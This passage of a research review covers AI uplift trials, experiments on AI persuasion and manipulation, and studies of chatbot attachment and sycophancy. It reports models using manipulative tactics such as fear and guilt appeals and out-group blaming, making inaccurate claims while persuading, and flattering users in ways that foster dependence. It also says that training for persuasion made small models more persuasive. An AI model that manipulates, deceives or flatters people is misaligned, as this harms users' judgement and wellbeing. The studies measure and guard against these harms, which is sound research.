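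In the survey afterwards, experts rated several LLM features as useful, even though the experts' own measured performance had hardly changed. An earlier trial of programmers found a similar gap between belief and performance.

### Experienced programmers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial extended the crossover design by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

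Tasks can take minutes or days, so METR measured the effect in proportion to the length of the task. Programmers first predicted how long each one would take without AI, and METR then fitted an equation of this form:

log(actual time) = a + b × log(predicted time) + c × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not)

The predictions help account for large differences in task length, and c gives the effect of AI. A c of about 0.17 means that time increases by a factor of e^0.17, or 1.19. Programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and METR gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

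Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the programmers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, told Davison that the study could not fully explain why.

The result applies to experts working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the results of repeating the trial elsewhere if the effects varied as much as they do in medicine and economics. A new trial might then find anything from a 55% fall in working time to a 193% rise, even with no improvement in AI. The finding about self-reports is more useful today than the 19% figure, because it shows that people who do a task regularly can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

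### The follow-up and the newest estimate

METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI sped programmers up, though the intervals for both groups studied included no effect. Ten of the original programmers took part again, and METR estimated that AI reduced the time they took by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

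The programmers' reluctance to work without AI probably made these estimates too low. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI cuts that time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. The overall saving is 30%. If the programmer submits only the first 60 tasks because the others would be too tedious without AI, the measured saving will be 10%.

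Agents also made time harder to measure. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of the finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, and a comparison of time alone leaves this out.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, tried a design that avoids the refusals. All participants had AI and did the same task, making a model-training program run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

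Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. However, the result shows only how much more one model helps than another on a single task. It cannot replace the 2025 estimates, which compared working with AI to working without it.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes covering more tasks by having engineers attempt a standard set of about 50 with each new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. Researchers would compare the engineers' times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. Those estimates could be badly wrong, but this would not affect comparisons between models, because the same estimates would be used for each one.

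### Why self-reports run high

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR asked. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

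Gains in speed and value can differ without anyone making a mistake, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR distinguishes three measures: uplift on the old tasks, uplift on the new ones, and uplift in value. For example, a researcher might once have spent a 40-hour week entirely on data analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building charts that would have taken 70 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 16 hours of analysis.

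| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 40 / 30 | 1.33 times |
| Speed on the tasks now done | (40 + 70) / 40 | 2.75 times |
| Value of the week's work | (40 + 16) / 40 | 1.4 times |

An employer usually cares most about value, while a worker asked about time savings may well give the second figure.

Some answers were probably also wrong. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR recommends asking managers, who may be less biased, about the value of their employees' work.

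Researchers can also use records of what people did instead of asking them, but this has a similar weakness. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an LLM to read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Like the measure in the second row of the table, this method counts tasks that people might never have done without AI, so the figures are more of an upper limit on the productivity gain than an estimate of it.

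The gap between perceived and measured speedups can be just as wide inside an AI company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

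These figures measure different things, because a company speeds up less than each of its employees if they all have to wait for the same computers or decisions. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Its own estimate is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the assessment was made public, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

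### More code, but not as much more software

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, but the results still depend on what researchers count. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed similarly without it, a stronger assumption than a randomised trial needs.

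After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of completed work items and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether each item had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain, and found no sign that it had.

A study of more than 100,000 programmers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found an even wider gap. Agents that worked alongside programmers increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* The researchers attributed the gap to the later stages of the work, which still depend on people. Chen and Stratton's records show this happening in code review, where reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent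 back a larger share of the changes after firms adopted agents.

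## Testing whether a model can persuade or manipulate people

In a persuasion study, the participant is the target of the model's influence, rather than someone the model helps to achieve a goal, as in an uplift trial. Researchers measure how the conversation changes that person. They can tell from a transcript that a model appealed to fear, but not whether the appeal worked, because that also depends on who read it and what they already believed.

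### Choosing the scenario, the measure and the participants

Researchers first choose a scenario, which specifies what the person wants from the conversation and how they use the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a purchase is in a different position from someone who debates a policy with it as part of a survey. The scenario should resemble the situation in which the feared harm would occur.

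Researchers then decide which effect on the person to measure, which requires stating how they think the model's behaviour leads to the harm. If the worry is that flattery makes people trust bad financial advice, the study has to vary how much the model flatters people and record what they do with their money, rather than whether they liked the chatbot.

The last choice is whether to use live participants, logs of real conversations, or simulated users. Companies hold most of the logs. Simulated users can replace people where an experiment would be unsafe, for example with children. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at UK AISI, Gausen (2025) described automated tests as the most common approach and randomised trials as the gold standard for measuring effects on people.

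### What the studies mean by persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

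Gausen treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities, and lists relationship-seeking as a third. Relationship-seeking is when a model encourages users to treat it as a social partner, and it takes weeks to study properly.

Under DeepMind's definitions, an attempt to manipulate someone is itself a harm, even if the person sees through it, because it fails to respect their judgement. If the attempt succeeds, the resulting belief or action may also harm them. The team therefore measured both how often the model tries manipulative tactics (propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

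### DeepMind's nine experiments

The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, it ran one experiment on public policy, one on personal finance and one on health. All nine experiments followed the same steps.

1. Participants gave a starting view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, it was how they would split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, which of two food supplements they preferred.
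2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Two groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one side. The third group turned over static cards that also favoured one side.
3. Participants gave their view again on the same scale.
4. They then had the chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and they could commit part of a bonus payment: by donating it to a campaign group, investing it in their chosen strategy or spending it on a trial of the supplement.
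5. The researchers explained what had really happened, and participants had to pass a quiz on the explanation.

In both conversation groups, the model's hidden instructions gave it the same kind of goal. Under explicit steering, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they did not mention the tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

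Participants who initially opposed the assigned side counted as switching if they ended past the midpoint of the scale. Those who already agreed or were neutral counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

This table gives the percentages for switching and for committing money, calculated from the study's counts for all three countries together.

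| | Static cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. With explicit steering, the odds of switching in finance were 3.44 times those in the card group, compared with 2.10 times in policy and 1.42 times in health. The model also strengthened the existing view of 49% of participants in finance, while the cards did so for 17%.

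Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people signed a policy petition after talking to the model, compared with 34% after the cards, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. In finance, the model raised the share of people who invested their bonus but did not significantly raise the share who asked for an adviser. In health, it had no significant effect on either action. With non-explicit steering, it strengthened 50% of existing preferences, compared with 58% for the cards.

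The investment result is also hard to interpret as persuasion. Participants put their bonus into whichever strategy they ended up with, so those who had resisted the model could invest too. The conversation may simply have made people more confident.

### What the static cards isolate

The cards and the model both presented a one-sided case, so comparing them removes the effects of reading such a case and of answering the same question twice. The remaining difference is the effect of having a conversation with the model instead of reading the cards.

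Many things could produce that difference. The model could offer more arguments than the six cards, answer questions and respond to each person's doubts. The conversation also required people to pay attention for at least five exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance the discussion may have helped people engage with technical details, which would be closer to teaching than to manipulation. In the outcome measures, a person who changed their mind after a good argument counts the same as one who gave in to pressure.

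Another group could have talked to a model that explained both options evenly. This would have shown how much of the effect came from conversation and how much from the model taking a side. A group that received no information would have shown how much the cards themselves influenced people.

The strength of the cards also affects comparisons between topics. DeepMind describes the model as least effective in health, yet under explicit steering a larger share of people switched supplements than switched sides on a policy. The health result looks weak because 46% of people switched after seeing only the cards. Those cards imitated user reviews, such as one claiming that a sleep aid had worked in 15 minutes, while the finance cards imitated analysts' views. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training. The experiments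 cannot separate these explanations.

### Why more attempts did not mean more success

To measure propensity, the team had a language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. However, the share of people who switched sides was similar, at 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference well within chance.

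Explicit steering did work better on some measures in other experiments, leading more people to switch supplements and more to strengthen their preference for a fund. The team did not measure how often the model used tactics in those experiments, so they cannot show whether the extra tactics caused the difference. The ban on deception in the other condition might also explain it.

Individual tactics also had no consistent relationship with success. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

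The counts are also rough. The automated checker agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57.3% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. People also disagreed about what counted as manipulation. A developer can use the counts to see whether a new model attempts manipulation more often than an old one, but not to estimate how many people it would influence.

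In conversations with simulated users, the rates of manipulative replies were 64.5% and 22.3%, at least twice those with real people. The team attributes this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Simulated patients in the Oxford trial also behaved differently from real ones.

### What the differences between countries show

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to sign up for something or commit money, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Participants in the UK and the US were more alike, differing significantly in 5 of 12 comparisons.

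These tests combined all three conditions, including the cards, so they show only that people in different countries responded differently to the experiment as a whole. The model's effect may have been no different in India, because Indian participants may have been more willing to donate or seek advice regardless of what they read. The materials also differed, with separate policies and funds for India. To find out whether the model's effect varies by country, researchers would have to compare results with the model against results with the cards within each country, then see whether that difference changes between countries.

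Akbulut and colleagues are still right to advise against assuming that a result from one country holds in another. But a developer could not use these tests to determine where its model is most manipulative.

### The largest experiments on political persuasion

DeepMind's policy experiments covered three proposals in each country. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. To find out what makes a model persuasive, they varied its size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user.

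Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Comparing the groups therefore measures the whole effect of talking to a persuasive model, including the effect of the information it provides, whereas DeepMind's comparison measures the difference between the effects of a model and one-sided cards.

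The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised average agreement by 11.8 points. Many small shifts can produce that average, so it does not mean that 11.8% of people changed sides. An August 2024 version of the same model raised agreement by 8.6 points. The two versions were probably the same size, yet the difference between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers predicted from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

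Three other methods had effects of very different sizes:

- **Training for persuasion.** The team trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This added 2.3 points on average for open models. It raised a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o.
- **Instructions.** Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen and draw out their experiences, worked less well than the simple instruction.
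- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons, or training it on such information, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

The personalisation result eases a common fear that models will persuade people by exploiting detailed profiles of them. But it applies only to the kind of data used here, which included age, politics and a short written explanation, and not to months of private conversations. The training result is more worrying, because a group with modest resources could make a small model about as persuasive as a leading one, and no company could withdraw it.

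The team also gave some participants a 200-word message from a model instead of a conversation with one. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. As with DeepMind's cards, part of this advantage may come from conversations containing more material.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Models persuaded people most when they made many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with another model, whose ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were more accurate than not. But for the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the team told it to rely on information and 78% under other instructions.

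The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system.

False claims do not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly, but it became no more persuasive. More likely, persuasive models make more errors because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones. A persuasive model might still be accurate, but a developer who selects only for persuasion will probably get more errors.

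### Newer models against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Participants chatted by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. The control group discussed a neutral subject with a chatbot, which accounts for any effect of chatting itself.

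The models beat members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The models still led by 4.1 points after the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the model would have said at any point in their past conversations.

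In another condition, the researchers made the models write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. The average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from how much a model can write in the time available. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the result does not show which matters more.

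Comparing a model with a live human persuader is fairer than comparing it with recorded material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that compared chatbot conversations of up to 500 seconds with 30- to 60-second videos of a human advocate, so any advantage for the chatbot might be due to the extra time. By contrast, the debaters and canvassers had the same ten-turn limit as the models, although the coached debaters' conversations averaged only 4.7 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted models. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared answers or use voice and facial expression, which canvassers normally rely on.

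### Does a change of opinion lead to action?

A large shift in attitude on a 100-point scale may matter little if it does not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

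The strategies that changed opinion most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinion but the worst at getting people to sign (16.2 points). Letting the model combine all the strategies produced the most signatures (23.7 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinion could therefore miss a model's ability to get supporters to act.

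The researchers found no correlation between the two kinds of effect, but they tested only eight strategies. Their estimate of 0.18 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship remains possible.

The later comparison with canvassers included a real donation. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had for years raised money for. On average, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

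### The objection about paid participants

All these experiments paid people to take part. Critics can argue that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear, soon forget the conversation, and would never have had it in ordinary life. The researchers have good replies to the first two objections but largely concede the third.

Participants signed their names to petitions or gave up money, which makes politeness a less likely explanation for the results. They also had the same reasons to please the researchers whether they talked to a human persuader or a model, so a wish to please cannot easily explain why the models were more persuasive.

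The effects also outlasted the session, though they shrank considerably. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations with the newer models or with people. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Inattentive or insincere answers are unlikely to explain an effect that lasts this long. But a two-point shift is much less concerning than a 13-point one, and the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

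The weakest point is that people might not talk to such a model unless they were paid. Participants in the *Science* experiments could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which suggests some interest. But they had signed up for a survey and had little else competing for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would hold long political discussions with a model outside a survey.

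The number of people who talk to a chatbot limits its total effect on opinion. If one adult in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 13 points, average opinion across the country would move by 0.13 points, and about 0.02 points of that would remain after several months if the effect faded as it did in the follow-up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracy, mainly because it was hard to get many people to talk to them. Those estimates predate the newest models and the growth in their use, and people who already consult a chatbot every day would not have to be recruited to talk to it.

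The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a model can influence someone in a ten-minute conversation, but not of how many votes or purchases it would change.

### The limit on causing real harm

Experiments on harmful manipulation cannot ethically cause the harm they are meant to predict, such as the loss of someone's savings. DeepMind therefore invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, kept the sums small and made no real investments. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

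These precautions limit what can be concluded from the results. A participant who switched from one fictitious fund to another had not necessarily made a worse choice, so the study measured influence rather than harm. Its outcomes also fall well short of the "significant harm" required for the EU's AI Act to prohibit a manipulative system. People might guard their real savings more carefully than a £1 bonus, or they might be easier to influence when frightened or in debt. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. DeepMind is exploring how to study more serious situations ethically, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

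The petition study instead used real actions that few people would consider harmful, such as supporting better treatment of farm animals. Participants consented and could abandon the petition at any stage, and the researchers explained the study to them afterwards. The model did not reveal during the conversation that it was trying to persuade them.

Even mild studies can have lasting effects on participants. If a model has made false claims and participants' opinions are still different a month later, researchers should tell them that the model was meant to persuade them and also correct the claims.

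Publishing the data carries risks. Hackenburg and colleagues released their analysis code and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, which often contain personal information. Someone could also use transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved to train a more persuasive model, as the *Science* team did with its own conversations.

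## Testing effects on attachment and wellbeing over time

In a persuasion experiment, researchers can take most measurements in one session and check later how much of the effect remains. Attachment and loneliness are harder to study because the treatment is repeated use. People may come to rely on a chatbot, get used to its manner or lose interest, so an effect in the first session may grow, fade or reverse over the following weeks. Researchers therefore have to ask the same people the same questions many times.

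### A trial that varied warmth in doses

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) from the University of Oxford and UK AISI studied how people respond when a model behaves more or less like a friend. They made relationship-seeking models joke, claim feelings or experiences of their own, and show a personal interest in the user.

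Researchers can tell a model to be warm, but a user can undo the instruction by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. From thousands of pairs of friendly and distant replies, they derived a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes friendly replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer of the model. They multiplied this vector by a dose, λ:

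new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model (Llama 3.1 70B) behaved as usual at λ = 0, was most relationship-seeking at +1, and was coldest and most formal at −1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The team also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models given only instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

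The vector changed sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) as well as warmth. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects on participants may come from flattery.

For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomised three factors:

- **Dose:** −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **Topic:** the participant's emotional and personal life, or debates about UK policy.
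- **Memory:** the model either received summaries of earlier conversations or started afresh each time.

This gave 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. Every participant counted towards all three comparisons, so there were about 400 people at each dose and 1,000 for each topic. The main comparison was between the two positive doses and the two negative ones, leaving out λ = 0, where users could more easily change the model's manner through conversation.

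Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation, answered questions about attachment on Fridays, and completed standard questionnaires on loneliness, anxiety, depression and wellbeing at the start and end of the study. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and this share did not differ between the arms. With so few dropouts, a model's average rating could not rise much just because people who disliked it had left.

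A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions about a month later.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effects

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases. In this trial, the curves for engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1. Testing only the ordinary model and the warmest one would have missed the peak and probably underestimated how much warmth can affect these outcomes. The doses were half a unit apart, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

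Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the median for 2025 models was λ = 0.28, not far below the most powerful dose. These placements are approximate because another language model scored the replies.

### What changed over the month

In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. A one-session study would have overstated the later gap almost threefold. Participants found both kinds of model about equally helpful throughout.

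Attachment did not fade in the same way. The team measured "separation distress" by asking participants how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Agreement was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so it looks more like a reaction to the ending than a steady build-up. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

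To avoid relying only on self-reports, the team told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing, but 44% did it. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had had only one conversation. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between warm and distant models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, so some may have done it only out of politeness.

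### Liking, wanting and what they mean for training

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. They usually go together, but a person can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting with separation distress. They then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell.

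| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% who wanted the model more but liked it less as showing signs of dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, compared with political ones with a distant model, the estimate was one for every 11. These are not clinical diagnoses. The classification counts any rise in wanting or fall in liking, however slight, and measures wanting with a single question about sadness.

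The results matter for training because developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies in short interactions. Training on first-session ratings, when the warm models led by 11 points, would push a model towards warmth more strongly than users' opinions a month later would justify. The warm models still led by 4 points at the end, so collecting ratings later would weaken that push but not reverse it. A developer who wants to avoid encouraging dependency also has to measure wanting and wellbeing, because ratings of enjoyment don't cover them.

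### No visible gain in wellbeing

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and distant groups had similar emotional and social health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) for emotional health and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) for social health, which covers loneliness and social ties. These intervals rule out a large average effect, but a few vulnerable people could still have been badly affected. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to politics.

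That difference could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. People who had discussed emotions for a month were no different from the single-conversation group, while those who had discussed politics were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the main downside of emotional conversations may be that people miss what they could have gained from doing something else. This is tentative because the team did not randomly assign people between the two studies. The size of the political gain is also unclear because the paper's estimate of 0.09 is barely inside its interval of 0.08 to 0.25.

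Giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a five-day Google DeepMind trial with 992 people who sought relationship advice. Changes in how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Neither trial tested an assistant that had built up years of private history with its user.

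### The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without AI

In a four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less with other people. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

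| Claim | Can the trial test it? |
|---|---|
| Voice affects loneliness differently from text | Yes, because chance decided who used which |
| A month with ChatGPT makes people less lonely | No, because nobody went without it |
| Using ChatGPT more makes people lonelier | No, because participants chose how much to use it |

Even the first claim depends on how the data are analyzed. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the assigned condition affected time spent. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Comparing people with equal use therefore loses the benefit of random assignment. For example, six minutes a day is about average with the engaging voice, but a text user who chats that long may be unusually keen. The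 abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Researchers can include a control group that doesn't use the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial that randomly assigned 486 students either to use a purpose-built wellbeing app or to have only their universities' existing support. The trial tested the whole product, including its exercises and reminders, so its result would not carry over to a general chatbot.

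### People follow personal advice but feel no better for it

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI tested whether advice from a chatbot changes people's lives after the conversation ends. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

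By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. Even among those who described a very severe problem, 62% said they had. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, the figure was 59.5%. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers.

Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the hobby group, but two to three weeks later there was no difference. Talking about a hobby had given the hobby group, which served as the control, a brief lift, so the initial gap does not mean that advice damaged people's mood. If the team had measured wellbeing only once, it might have reported a harm or missed the initial gap, depending on when it measured.

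People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but the same was true of hobby suggestions. People who act on suggestions may simply be more ready to change something in their lives. Discussing problems with GPT-4o was no better than discussing hobbies with it, but because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial does not show how either compares with talking to a friend or to nobody.

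The team also screened every reply and replaced potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The low number is somewhat reassuring about ordinary problems, but the trial tested single conversations in the general population, not months of use by people in crisis.

### Flattering models

Flattery is one of the likelier ways for a chatbot to please people without helping them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict, yet they trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic model's answers contained less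 about the other person and their point of view, which may explain why people became less willing to repair the conflict.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed such effects for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. Including a neutral version allowed the researchers to separate the effects of flattery from those of being challenged.

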